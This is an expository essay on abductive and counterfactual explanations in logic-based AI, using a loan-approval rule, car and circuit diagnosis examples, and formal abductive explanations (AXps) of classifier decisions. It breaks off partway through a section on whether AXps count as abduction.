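# Counterfactual and Abductive Explanation in Logic-Based AI

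## Background: outcomes, reasons and a loan example

Abductive and counterfactual explanations are two ways to explain an outcome, which can be an observation, a conclusion or a decision. An abductive explanation gives a hypothesis or a set of facts from which the outcome follows. A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby case in which the outcome would have been different. Suppose a bank's software refuses Ana a loan. An abductive explanation might be "you had no guarantor and no steady job", and a counterfactual one might be "with a guarantor you would have been approved". Both can be true and come from the same lending rule. Ana can use the first to check that the refusal followed from the rule, and the second to find something she might change.

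### Systems that reason by logic

A logic-based AI system stores knowledge as formulas and draws conclusions from them by inference. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes two components, a knowledge base that holds a domain's facts and rules in symbolic form and a general-purpose inference engine that works on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the earliest expert systems (programs built to reproduce a specialist's judgement) consisted entirely of procedural rules, and only later generations kept background knowledge in a separate component. The entry treats this modularity as essential for explanation. If the rule about guarantors is stored in one place as a formula, a program can cite it, work out what follows from it, and apply it to altered facts.

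A natural way to explain a program's answer is to show a log of its steps. First-generation expert systems did this, but Čyras and colleagues recount the complaint that these logs left out the system's goals and strategy. Logs are even less helpful for programs that search for a solution by trial and error, because most of the logged steps are dead ends.

Logic-based AI includes several kinds of system. A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which the system derives answers to queries. A diagnosis system uses a model of a device or a patient to look for faults or illnesses that would account for the observations.

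Classifiers are a less obvious fit for logic. A classifier maps each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", and engineers usually get it by training on data, without writing any rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the products of machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic. That seems a fair description of how a model is trained, but the trained model is a fixed function, and for some kinds of model one can write formulas that describe the function exactly. Čyras and colleagues cite work that turns a Bayesian network classifier into a single propositional formula, so that one can classify an input by checking what it logically implies. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) surveys the research that has grown from this idea since 2018 and 2019. Researchers give the formulas to automated reasoners, such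 as SAT solvers (programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula), and compute explanations from the results. These computations are intractable in the worst case, though Marques-Silva argues that the worst case often doesn't arise in practice.

### The loan rule

The running example is small enough to check by hand. The bank looks at three yes-or-no features of an applicant: G, a guarantor; I, a good income; and J, a steady job. Its rule is:

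**approve if and only if G or (I and J)**

So an applicant needs either a guarantor, or a good income together with a steady job. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different applicants.

| Guarantor (G) | Good income (I) | Steady job (J) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
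| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse (Ana) |

Ana has none of the three. The logic is the same whether the rule was typed into a knowledge base by a loan officer or translated from a trained decision tree.

Each row's three feature values make up an *instance*, which is an input to a classifier with a value for every feature. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses the word this way. Other authors also include the classifier's decision in the instance, but this makes little difference because the input determines the decision. The *background theory* is the set of formulas that the person asking takes as given, which here is the lending rule.

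The main relation here is *entailment*. A entails B when B is true in every case in which A is true. In the table, all four rows with a guarantor end in approval, so the rule together with G entails approval. The rule together with a good income does not entail approval, because the applicant with a good income and nothing else is refused, and one such row is enough to rule out entailment. Entailment covers all possible cases, including hypothetical applicants. In the general scheme that Čyras and colleagues use, a system produces an outcome from some information when the knowledge base and that information together entail the outcome.

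A set of formulas is *consistent* when at least one case makes all of them true. "This applicant has a guarantor" and "the bank refuses this applicant" are each possible, but no row contains both, so the pair is inconsistent with the rule. If no case makes A true, then "B is true in every case in which A is true" holds trivially for any B, so a contradiction entails everything. Without a consistency requirement, a definition of explanation that asked only for entailment would let a contradiction explain everything.

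A set of facts that entails an outcome still entails it when irrelevant facts are added. If having a guarantor ensures approval, then so does having a guarantor and a good income, or a guarantor and an interest in chess. Definitions therefore include a *minimality* condition, which can take two forms. A qualifying set is *subset-minimal* if none of its proper subsets qualifies, and *cardinality-minimal* if no other qualifying set has fewer members. Suppose another applicant, Ben, has a guarantor, a good income and a steady job. His guarantor alone ensures approval, and so do his income and job together, though neither does so by itself. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the set containing just the guarantor is cardinality-minimal. Every cardinality-minimal set is also subset-minimal, but Ben's income and job show that the converse does not always hold.

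Most definitions in this literature, including those in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), are based on subset-minimality. Under this criterion, a single outcome can have many explanations, some longer than others, and someone still has to choose among them. Čyras and colleagues list size and proof depth among the usual tie-breakers.

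### Three questions under one word

People use "explanation" for the answers to at least three questions, and much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

Diagnosis explains an outcome by proposing a fact that is not yet known. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a simple example in which the background theory has one rule, that Covid-19 implies breathlessness. When a patient is breathless, a doctor can use the rule backwards and propose Covid-19 as an explanation. The doctor may be wrong, because the rule and the symptom do not entail that the patient has Covid-19. This is classical abduction, which means finding a hypothesis, not yet known to be true, that is consistent with the background theory and together with it entails the outcome. For knowledge bases, *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches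 for Explainable Planning* (2020) credits the idea to Hector Levesque, who asked in 1989 what it would take to believe a formula that one does not yet believe.

Even in diagnosis, we must also decide what sort of hypothesis counts as an explanation, because logic does not determine which sort the doctor wants. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) points out that a doctor can explain the same symptoms by naming a disease or by naming the risk factors that may have led to them.

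**What in the known input sufficed?** A justification answers this question. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses description logics, a family of logics for stating which individuals belong to which classes. In its example, a company hires anyone who is both qualified and an AI expert, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an AI expert. A justification for "Alice is hired" is a subset-minimal part of the knowledge base that entails it. Here it consists of the two rules and three facts: Alice is qualified, she publishes in machine learning, and machine learning is an AI topic. All five were already in the knowledge base, so the task is to pick them out from everything else there. Ana's answer "you had no guarantor and no steady job" is of this kind, because her application form recorded both.

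The terminology here is confusing. Researchers who study classifiers call such sufficient sets "abductive explanations", although they involve no hypothesising, and Létoffé and colleagues note that the link to logic-based abduction has become controversial. "Justification" also has a second meaning. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it for an account of why a decision is good, which need not reflect how the system reached it. "Lending to people without steady work is risky" would be a justification in that sense, but it would not help anyone check whether the software applied its rule to Ana correctly.

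**What would have changed the result?** An answer to this question describes a hypothetical case. For example, Ana has no guarantor, but she could be told "with a guarantor you would have been approved". *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), which also discusses a loan applicant, observes that such answers hold everything else about the person as fixed as possible, and so can leave a lot unmentioned. If an applicant has a steady job and nothing else, "with a good income you would have been approved" is true, but only because of the job, which it doesn't mention. The same sentence is false for someone without a job or a guarantor. The longer statement "a good income and a steady job guarantee approval" holds for every applicant.

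The same formal method can answer more than one of these questions, which is partly why they get mixed up. Mahmood and colleagues also consider Bob, who is qualified but publishes in pure mathematics, and whom the company does not hire. They use abduction to find what one would have to add to the knowledge base for "Bob is hired" to follow. It would be enough to add that Bob publishes in machine learning, or that he works in the field. This inference has the same form as the doctor's inference about Covid-19, but it is much closer to saying what would have got Bob the job than to discovering something about him. The method works here because the knowledge base leaves open whether Bob publishes in machine learning, so adding that claim creates no contradiction. Ana's form gives a value for every feature, so reaching "approve" requires changing a recorded fact rather than adding a missing one.

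Čyras and colleagues also sort explanations by the question they answer, but they put diagnosis and justification into one family, which they call attributive. This is logically reasonable, since in both cases some information entails the outcome. But the difference is large for Ana, because facts recorded on her form and facts somebody has guessed call for quite different responses. Bob would probably ask why the company hired Alice rather than him. This question contrasts a fact that holds with a foil that does not, and it can draw on more than one kind of answer.

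### Where the two accounts come from

Both accounts are older than the systems that use them. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for a pattern of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives it in three steps: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. Peirce meant this for the stage at which scientists form hypotheses, before they test them, and it justifies no more than suspecting A.

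Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, required more of an explanation than Peirce did. In their opening example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, so the mercury sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. For Hempel and Oppenheim, general laws and particular conditions explain the drop and the rise because together they entail both. They also required the explaining sentences to be true, not just well supported, because otherwise a correct explanation could stop being correct when the evidence changed. Peirce's pattern is recognisably diagnosis, while theirs is closer to justification, with laws of nature in place of the bank's lending rule.

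The counterfactual account owes most to David Lewis. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) argued against theories that define a cause as any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws of nature, suffice for the effect. Researchers later adopted a very similar definition for explaining classifiers. Lewis objected that such a set can include things that are not causes. For example, if only a fire could have produced some smoke, then the smoke and the laws together guarantee that there was a fire, but the smoke did not start it. Lewis started instead from the idea that a cause makes a difference, in that the effect would not have occurred without it. To determine when such a conditional is true, he compared possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one. Roughly, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when making A and C true together requires a smaller departure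 from the actual world than making A true without C.

Both accounts face problems as general theories. *Peirce on Abduction* reports that virtually no philosopher of science now thinks entailment is enough for explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) finds that some forty years of debate have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual analysis of causation. Much of the difficulty concerns causes in the physical world, where nobody has a full list of the laws. The loan software is an easier case because its table shows both what suffices for a decision and what would reverse it.

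Some of the problems with these accounts still arise in the loan example. The bank would approve Ben even if he lost only his guarantor, only his income or only his job. No single feature makes a difference to his result, though he has two separate sets of features that each guarantee it. Lewis thought that cases with several sufficient causes at once, none of which pre-empts the others, were poor tests of a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgements about them. But such cases are ordinary with a classifier, and a definition has to give some answer for Ben.

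## Abduction: a hypothesis that entails the outcome

Peirce thought that abduction was how new ideas enter science. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's second premise, that the surprising fact would be a matter of course if A were true, already contains the hypothesis A, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Frankfurt also considered a more modest reading, on which abduction selects the hypotheses worth testing from those people already have. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same fact, and abduction would select all of them.

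AI researchers avoid both objections rather crudely, by having the program search only among hypotheses that someone has specified in advance. Such a program never produces a new idea in Peirce's sense, but its task is precisely defined.

### The formal problem

A problem of classical abduction has three parts: a background theory T, a set H of candidate hypotheses, and an observation M. A solution is a set E of members of H such that:

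- T together with E is consistent;
- T together with E entails M;
- no proper subset of E meets both of these conditions.

Eiter and Makino define the task in nearly these words in *On Computing all Abductive Explanations*. Entailment is a strict version of Peirce's "matter of course". The definition drops his requirement that the observation be surprising, so a program will explain ordinary observations as well as strange ones. Researchers later used the same conditions to explain classifiers' decisions, with known feature values in place of hypotheses.

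Suppose a car will not start. T contains three rules:

- if the battery is flat, the car does not start;
- if the tank is empty, the car does not start;
- if the battery is flat, the lights do not come on.

H contains "the battery is flat" and "the tank is empty", and M is "the car does not start". The driver then tries the lights and they come on, so we add that fact to T.

| Hypotheses assumed | With T, entails that the car does not start? | Consistent before the driver tries the lights? | Consistent once the lights are on? |
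|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | yes |
| empty tank | yes | yes | yes |
| flat battery | yes | yes | no |
| both | yes | yes | no |

Before the driver tries the lights, there are two solutions, the empty tank and the flat battery. Assuming both faults also accounts for the dead car, but minimality excludes that set because either fault alone is enough. Once the lights are on, a flat battery contradicts T, so the entailment in its row is trivial. The consistency condition therefore rules out the flat battery, leaving the empty tank as the only solution.

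This doesn't prove that the tank is empty. The starter motor may have failed, but H doesn't include that hypothesis. An abductive conclusion depends on the list of candidates, and a short list can make the conclusion look much more certain than it is.

If "the lights are on" were in M instead of T, the problem would have no solution, because neither an empty tank nor a flat battery entails it. Poole raises a similar puzzle in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*. A device receives a 4 and outputs a 16, and the observation could be either "4 went in and 16 came out" or "if 4 goes in, 16 comes out". The engineer supplied the 4, so it needs no explanation. Poole's simplest answer is to treat the input as given and explain only the output.

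If T entails that M is false, no added hypothesis can explain M, because adding formulas to T cannot remove its contradiction with M. Explaining M then requires giving up part of T, which is studied in belief revision.

### Theorist, logic programs and ontologies

*Explanation and Prediction* (Poole, 1989) describes Theorist, a system that reasons by making assumptions. The user supplies facts and a set of possible hypotheses. A *scenario* is a set of instances of those hypotheses that is consistent with the facts, and an *explanation* is a scenario that, together with the facts, implies the observation.

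Theorist has two kinds of hypotheses. A *default*, which Poole glosses as "typically", is something the system may assume whenever nothing contradicts it. A *conjecture*, glossed as "possibly", may be assumed only to explain an observation. In one of Poole's examples, the conjectures are that a patient has a brain tumour and that a patient has a broken leg. The defaults are that tumours produce headaches and that broken legs are sore and bent. Given a bent leg, Theorist conjectures a broken leg and predicts a sore leg but no headache. If "has a broken leg" were a default, the system would assume that every patient had a broken leg unless something contradicted it.

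Abductive logic programming applies the same idea to logic programs. The programmer declares some predicates *abducible*, meaning the program may assume them without deriving them, and adds *integrity constraints* that no solution may violate. For the car, the two faults would be abducible, and one constraint would forbid a flat battery together with working lights. Ordinary logic programs treat whatever they cannot derive as false. What such a program entails has several competing definitions, so the same program can have different explanations under different definitions. The method also works for planning if a goal replaces M and possible actions replace the faults. A solution is then a set of actions that achieves the goal.

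An ontology is a knowledge base that defines classes and places individuals in them. When a statement that the curator expects to follow from the ontology doesn't, abduction can find what to add. In the example from Mahmood and colleagues, the missing conclusion is that Bob is hired, and it would follow if he had published in machine learning. The curator must restrict H, because otherwise the program can add "Bob is hired", which entails itself and is as small as any solution could be. Eiter and Makino call this the trivial explanation and set it aside. The driver in the car example knows that the car is dead, whereas the curator only thinks that the conclusion ought to follow. If every way of deriving it requires adding something false, the expectation was probably wrong.

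### Diagnosis without fault models

Abduction needs rules about what each fault does. An engineer with a new device may have the design and no record of how it fails. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, built a theory for this case. It has a system description SD, a list of components, and a set of observations OBS. The rules in SD cover normal behaviour only, for instance "if this and-gate is not abnormal, its output is 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1". Writing AB(c) for "component c is abnormal", a diagnosis is a subset-minimal set D of components for which the following is consistent:

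**SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in D} ∪ {not AB(c) for every other c}**

A diagnosis is a minimal set of assumed faults that removes the conflict between the design and the observations. If there is no conflict, the only diagnosis is the empty set.

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. The inputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1, but the circuit gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0. One diagnosis is that the exclusive-or gate X1 is faulty. X1's output is used to compute both digits, and if it were 0 instead of 1, both wrong digits would follow. The other two diagnoses each need two faulty gates, the second exclusive-or gate X2 and either the or-gate O1 or the and-gate A2.

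But "X1 is abnormal" doesn't entail that X1 outputs 0, because SD has no rules for faulty gates. The diagnosis is only consistent with the observed outputs, so Reiter's requirement is weaker than entailment. According to Poole, abductive diagnoses entail the observations, while in consistency-based diagnosis the observations entail that at least one of the diagnoses holds.

The weaker condition changes the answer for the car. Suppose SD contains only the rules that a car with a normal battery and a normal fuel supply starts, and that a normal battery makes the lights work. The car does not start, but the lights work. "The battery is abnormal" remains a diagnosis, because no rule excludes an abnormal battery that powers the lights. To eliminate this diagnosis, the engineer has to add a fault rule, such as "an abnormal battery does not power the lights".

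Minimal diagnoses can also leave out the true state of the device. If two of Poole's batteries in series give a combined reading of 1.456 volts, at least one must be abnormal, because a normal battery in his example gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. The minimal diagnoses are that one battery or the other is abnormal. Under his fault rules, a flat battery gives more than 0.3 and at most 1.2 volts, and a shorted one gives zero. The reading could therefore come from one normal and one shorted battery or from two flat ones, but preferring single faults rules out the second possibility. Poole notes that some researchers avoid this by treating a diagnosis as a lower limit, with further faults always possible.

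Either method can handle such cases with fault rules, but the rules differ. Poole writes rules from causes to symptoms for abduction, and from symptoms to possible causes for consistency-based diagnosis. The difference matters when someone discovers a new fault. Suppose a technician may have fitted undersized batteries, which give between 0.5 and 0.8 volts. The abductive knowledge base needs one more hypothesis and one more rule. In the consistency-based one, someone has to rewrite the statement that every battery is normal, shorted or flat, which is now false, and the rule that any voltage between 0.5 and 0.8 means a flat battery. Poole concludes that the two methods are equally powerful and that there may be no way to describe a domain independently of how a program will use the description.

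Console and Torasso (1991), in *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis*, place the two methods in one framework, with a range of definitions that require more or less of a diagnosis. They relate how much to require to how complete the model of the device is. This seems right, because an engineer cannot require a fault to entail the readings when no one knows what the fault does.

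### How hard the search is

Requiring explanations to entail the observation makes them computationally hard to find. The main result is due to Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob (1995). *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* reports their finding that deciding whether a propositional abduction problem has a solution is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

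The first level includes NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers can be checked quickly. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT). Finding values that make a long formula true may be hard, but checking given values only requires evaluating the formula. A proposed explanation E is harder to check. Confirming that T and E entail M requires showing that no assignment of true and false makes T and E true and M false, so checking a single assignment isn't enough. Abduction therefore nests one hard search inside another, with an outer search over sets of hypotheses and an inner search over assignments. Σ₂ᵖ-complete means that the problem is as hard as any with this nested form. In practice, a fast SAT solver can handle the inner search, but twenty hypotheses still allow 1,048,576 candidate sets, and every known method requires a search that grows faster than any polynomial in the worst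 case.

Restricting the form of the rules helps. A Horn theory contains only rules of the form "if a and b, then c" and prohibitions such as "not both a and b". The car's theory can be written this way, and checking entailment in a Horn theory is fast. Eiter and Makino give an algorithm that lists every nontrivial explanation of a single atomic statement from a Horn theory. The time needed to find each new explanation is polynomial in the size of the theory and the number of explanations already listed. This refuted Bart Selman and Hector Levesque's conjecture that listing the explanations is hard even when there are only a few.

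However, Selman and Levesque had also shown that if the explanations must come from a chosen set H, computing all of them, or even a modest number, is intractable for Horn theories. This matters because a sensible choice of H keeps out trivial and silly explanations. Eiter and Makino show that it is NP-complete to decide whether the absence of something has an explanation built from positive statements, even when the rules contain no cycles. They also show that it is intractable to decide whether a single explanation accounts for each of several observations, as a doctor wants to do when looking for one disease behind a patient's symptoms.

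### Whether entailment is enough

These definitions assume that a consistent, minimal hypothesis explains whatever it entails. Philosophers tested a similar assumption for decades. The thermometer example is based on Hempel's *deductive-nomological model* ("nomological" means "involving laws"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the model requires true premises that entail the outcome, including at least one law of nature that the argument needs. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but it isn't a law and doesn't explain why any particular member is bald. For Hempel, an explanation gives understanding by showing that the outcome was to be expected.

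Hempel didn't intend his model to cover everything people call explaining. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* excludes explaining the rules of a contest and explaining how to bake a Sacher torte. But even within the model's intended scope, some derivations meet its conditions without explaining anything.

When the sun stands at 45 degrees, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the length. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the angle and the same law. This second argument is just as valid and its premises are just as true, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres high. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow,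 not the other way round. Hempel could not simply add a causal requirement to his model, since he wanted to analyse causes in terms of laws, and the law here connects height and shadow in both directions.

The car example has the same problem. "If the battery is flat, the lights do not come on" is logically equivalent to "if the lights come on, the battery is not flat". If H includes "the lights are on", a program would give that as the explanation for why the battery is charged.

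One reply is to choose H carefully, including flagpole heights but not shadow lengths. This works, but whoever chooses H must already know which way causation runs, and the program cannot detect a mistake.

Another reply is to write the rules only from cause to effect, as Poole does for Judea Pearl's wet-grass problem. Suppose a knowledge base contains both the causal rule that rain makes grass wet and the evidential rule that wet grass suggests the sprinkler was on. A program told that it rained will infer that the grass is wet and then, absurdly, that the sprinkler was on. Poole keeps only the causal rules and lists rain and the sprinkler as conjectures. Given rain, the system predicts wet grass and wet shoes but cannot predict the sprinkler. Given that the grass is cold and shiny, it finds both possible causes, and either one predicts wet shoes. Here too, the direction comes from a convention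 followed by whoever writes the knowledge base. Poole warns that the "if-then" of logic does not express a causal link.

**Irrelevant premises.** Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In his best-known example, John Jones takes birth control pills regularly. No male who does so gets pregnant, so Jones doesn't get pregnant. The argument is sound and its general premise looks like a law, but the pills aren't the reason Jones doesn't get pregnant. In a similar example, someone hexes a sample of salt by touching it with a witch's wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the sample dissolves in water.

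Requiring E to be minimal removes irrelevant facts from E, but not irrelevant conditions from the rules in T. If T contains the rule that no male gets pregnant, then "Jones is male" is enough to entail that Jones does not get pregnant, and a set that also includes the pills is not minimal. But if T contains only the rule about males who take the pills, both facts are needed, and the pills belong to the only minimal explanation. Rules like this can easily arise if someone collects them from records in which every observed sample happened to be hexed.

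For a time, Salmon proposed a statistical test, by which the pills are irrelevant because the probability of pregnancy among males is the same with and without them. The test would identify the bad rule, but it requires data that T doesn't contain. It would not solve the flagpole problem, because different causal structures can produce the same statistical relations.

Few rules outside physics hold without exception. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given sperm or egg cell, but biologists know of cases where the law fails. Penicillin usually cures a streptococcus infection, but not always, so "Jones took penicillin" does not entail "Jones recovered". To handle such cases, Hempel proposed a second kind of explanation, in which the premises only have to make the outcome highly probable. Oddly, this means that nobody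 can explain a patient's unlikely recovery, even if everyone knows what the treatment did.

In Theorist, Poole instead represents each uncertain rule as a named default and treats its application as an assumption. The explanation of a sore leg then consists of "the leg is broken" and "broken legs are sore applies here", which together strictly entail the soreness. If this patient turns out to have no feeling in the leg, the system withdraws the second assumption and keeps the general knowledge. A rule that seldom applies can be a conjecture instead of a default, so even an improbable recovery can be explained. Entailment is arguably too easy to achieve this way, since the explanation partly assumes that the cause produced its effect in this case, but the assumption is at least explicit and open to challenge.

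Defaults also help with an old counterexample to Hempel's claim that explanations require laws. Someone who says that an inkwell fell over because a knee struck the desk seems to explain the spill without citing any law. Hempel replied that the speaker tacitly relies on a law connecting such impacts with such spills. A law of that kind without exceptions is hard to believe, but a default rule that knocking a desk tips over the inkwell on it is quite plausible.

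All these replies work to some extent, and each relies on a person to supply the missing information: which facts may count as hypotheses, which direction the rules run, or how much to trust a rule. The definition of abduction is therefore best read as a set of conditions for candidate explanations. The quality of the candidates depends on T and H.

### Ranking the rivals

Even with a well-chosen T and H, there are usually several solutions. Before the driver tried the lights, either a flat battery or an empty tank could explain why the car didn't start. Swapping "the battery is flat" with "the tank is empty" in the two rules about starting leaves the same two rules, so no comparison that uses only those rules can favour one fault over the other. Any preference has to come from outside them.

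Logic does allow some comparisons between explanations, and Poole discusses three orderings. An explanation is *minimal* if it stops being an explanation when any part of it is removed. Poole can't think of a situation in which anyone would want a non-minimal explanation, and proves that considering only minimal ones is safe, because if some explanation is true, then some minimal explanation is true.

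An explanation is *less presumptive* than another if the other, together with the facts, entails it. Suppose a patient has a sore leg, and the hypotheses are a broken leg and a broken tibia. Each gives a minimal explanation, since neither set of hypotheses contains the other. But a broken tibia entails a broken leg, so "the leg is broken" is less presumptive, and nothing in the observation singles out the tibia.

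The third ordering prefers explanations that assume less abnormality. Suppose we observe that Tweety flies. One explanation is that Tweety is a bird, and birds typically fly. Another is that Tweety is a flying emu, and flying emus fly. Neither explanation is less presumptive than the other, because emus are exceptions to the rule that birds fly, so flying emus need a separate rule. The third ordering picks the first explanation. Poole compares this ordering to the maxim "if there is nothing wrong, don't fix it", and concedes that it can miss the correct explanation, since some emus might fly.

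Poole advises against ranking explanations by how many assumptions they make. Small changes in how someone writes the knowledge base change the count, and fewer assumptions don't make an explanation likelier. Suppose all of a patient's symptoms would follow from either one disease that affects one person in 100,000 or two unrelated diseases together, each of which affects one person in 100. The chance of having both common diseases is one in 10,000, ten times the chance of having the rare one.

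Ranking explanations by probability favours vague ones, because an explanation is at least as probable as any other that entails it. "The leg is broken", for example, always does at least as well as "the tibia is broken". Poole gives an example in which this preference seems wrong. A library user borrows logic books and writes computer programs. The least presumptive explanation, the one that assumes least, is that the person is interested in logic and in computer science. An interest in formal AI assumes more, but it might well be the better explanation because it would account for both interests. Sometimes there is no least presumptive explanation, only an endless series in which each explanation assumes less than the one before.

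*Towards solving the multiple extension problem* (Neufeld and Poole, 1987) lists likelihood, cost, severity and fairness among the grounds for preferring one explanation to another. These grounds can conflict. A doctor may test first for an unlikely disease because it would kill the patient if missed. A mechanic may think the battery is more likely to be at fault but check the fuel gauge first because that takes only a second.

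## Abductive explanations of a classifier's decisions

When we explain a classifier's decision, the background theory is a formula that describes the classifier exactly, and the candidate hypotheses are the feature values of the instance. A mechanic, by contrast, works from an incomplete theory of the car and a list of faults that somebody had to think of. Ana's form supplies three hypotheses: no guarantor, no good income and no steady job. The task is to find out which of these were enough for the refusal.

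### The definition

Write κ for the classifier, v for the instance and 𝔽 for the set of all possible inputs. In the definition that Marques-Silva (2026) gives in *Trustable Explainable AI*, a set X of features is a *weak abductive explanation* if

**for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)**

An *AXp* (abductive explanation) is a subset-minimal weak abductive explanation. The condition for a weak abductive explanation must hold "for every x", so anyone who matches Ana on the features in X must get the same result as her.

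The pair "no guarantor and no steady job" is an AXp for Ana's refusal. It matches two rows of the table, Ana's and that of the applicant with only a good income, and the bank refuses both. Neither condition is enough alone. "No guarantor" matches four rows, including that of an applicant with a good income and a steady job, whom the bank approves. "No steady job" fails because the bank approves anyone with a guarantor. By the same reasoning, "no guarantor and no good income" is also an AXp, and there are no others.

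Marques-Silva also requires that κ predict more than one class. If a bank refused everybody, nothing on Ana's form would matter, so the empty set would be enough to guarantee refusal.

Two groups reached this definition independently. In mid-2018 Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche proposed *PI-explanations*, where PI stands for "prime implicant", a set of conditions that entails a formula and has no smaller subset that does. They compiled a two-class classifier into a single standardised formula, which can grow exponentially large. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided compilation in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their method, presented at a conference in early 2019, needs only some encoding of the model and a solver that can check entailment. PI-explanations and AXps are the same sets, which are also commonly called "sufficient reasons".

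### Dropping one value at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues compute an AXp by deletion. The program starts with all of the instance's values and removes them one at a time, putting a value back only if the remaining values no longer entail the decision.

At each step, the solver receives the remaining values, the encoding of the classifier and the negation of the decision, and searches for an input that makes all of them true. For Ana, this means looking for an approved applicant who matches her on everything still fixed. If there is none, the remaining values are sufficient. If there is one, the solver returns that applicant as a counterexample. Here is the run that begins with income:

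| Value removed | Values still fixed | Approved applicant who matches? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no good income | no guarantor, no steady job | none | leave out |
| no steady job | no guarantor | one with a good income and a steady job | put back |
| no guarantor | no steady job | one with a guarantor | put back |

The result is {no steady job, no guarantor}. If the program removes the job first, it leaves that value out but has to restore income, and the result is {no good income, no guarantor}. The guarantor's place in the order makes no difference, because both AXps contain it.

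One pass is enough, since removing more values can only let more applicants match. If removing a value lets an approved applicant match, removing it later would let the same applicant match, so the program never has to retry that value. A classifier with 100 features needs 100 queries.

The order in which features are removed also affects the length of the explanation. For Ben, who has all three advantages, removing the guarantor first leaves his income and job as the explanation, while removing his income and then his job leaves only the guarantor.

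Whoever sets the order in which features are tested also decides which explanation people receive. If the bank always tries to remove income first, no applicant in Ana's position will be told that income contributed to the refusal. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes tools that rank features by estimated importance and try to remove the least important first, which tends to give shorter explanations. The ranking can come from heuristics that offer no guarantees, because a bad ranking may lengthen the explanation but cannot make it insufficient.

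Finding an explanation by deletion is much easier than classical abduction. Eiter and Gottlob's hardness result concerns whether any solution exists, and here one always does, because the instance's full set of feature values guarantees the classifier's decision. Deletion therefore requires no search over sets of hypotheses, only the solver's search over inputs.

Finding a smallest AXp also requires a search over sets of features, which Ignatiev and colleagues guide by collecting counterexamples. For Ben, the program begins with no features fixed, and the solver might return the refused applicant who has none of the three advantages. Any explanation must exclude that applicant, so it must include at least one of guarantor, income and job. If the program then tries income, the solver returns the applicant with only a good income, so the explanation must include the guarantor or the job. If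 it tries the job next, the solver returns the applicant with only a job, so the explanation must include the guarantor or income. The guarantor is the only single feature that meets all three requirements, and it is sufficient. This is quick with three features, but in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Whether an AXp is a hypothesis

The members of an AXp are already known. Ana knew that she had no guarantor before she asked for an explanation, whereas the driver in the car example ended up with a suspected fault to check. The consistency condition of classical abduction is therefore met automatically. As Ignatiev and colleagues observe, the instance's values are consistent with the encoding, and so is every subset of them, so only entailment has to be tested. Ana does learn that two of her answers guaranteed the refusal whatever the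 third had been, but this is a fact about the bank's rule, and the solver reaches it by deduction.

The name "abductive explanation" (AXp) comes from logic-based abduction, according to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023). In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) object that the term is "misused", because abduction in general is not restricted to the values of one sample, whereas an AXp can only repeat some of them. Kolárik and colleagues give an example in their survey, where the task is to explain why x + y > 0, given that x > 0. One solution is y = 10, but y ≥ 0 is also a solution and is far more general. If y were 10 in the instance, an AXp could include y = 10 but not y ≥ 0.

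Marques-Silva calls this objection a "disconcerting qualm" and answers it by translating the AXp problem into Eiter and Gottlob's definition. Applied to Ana, the translation has these parts:

- Each feature gets a hypothesis. For example, h_G is true when an applicant's answer about guarantors is the same as Ana's.
- The observation o is true when the applicant's result is the same as Ana's.
- The background theory R consists of the encoded lending rule and the definitions of these new symbols.

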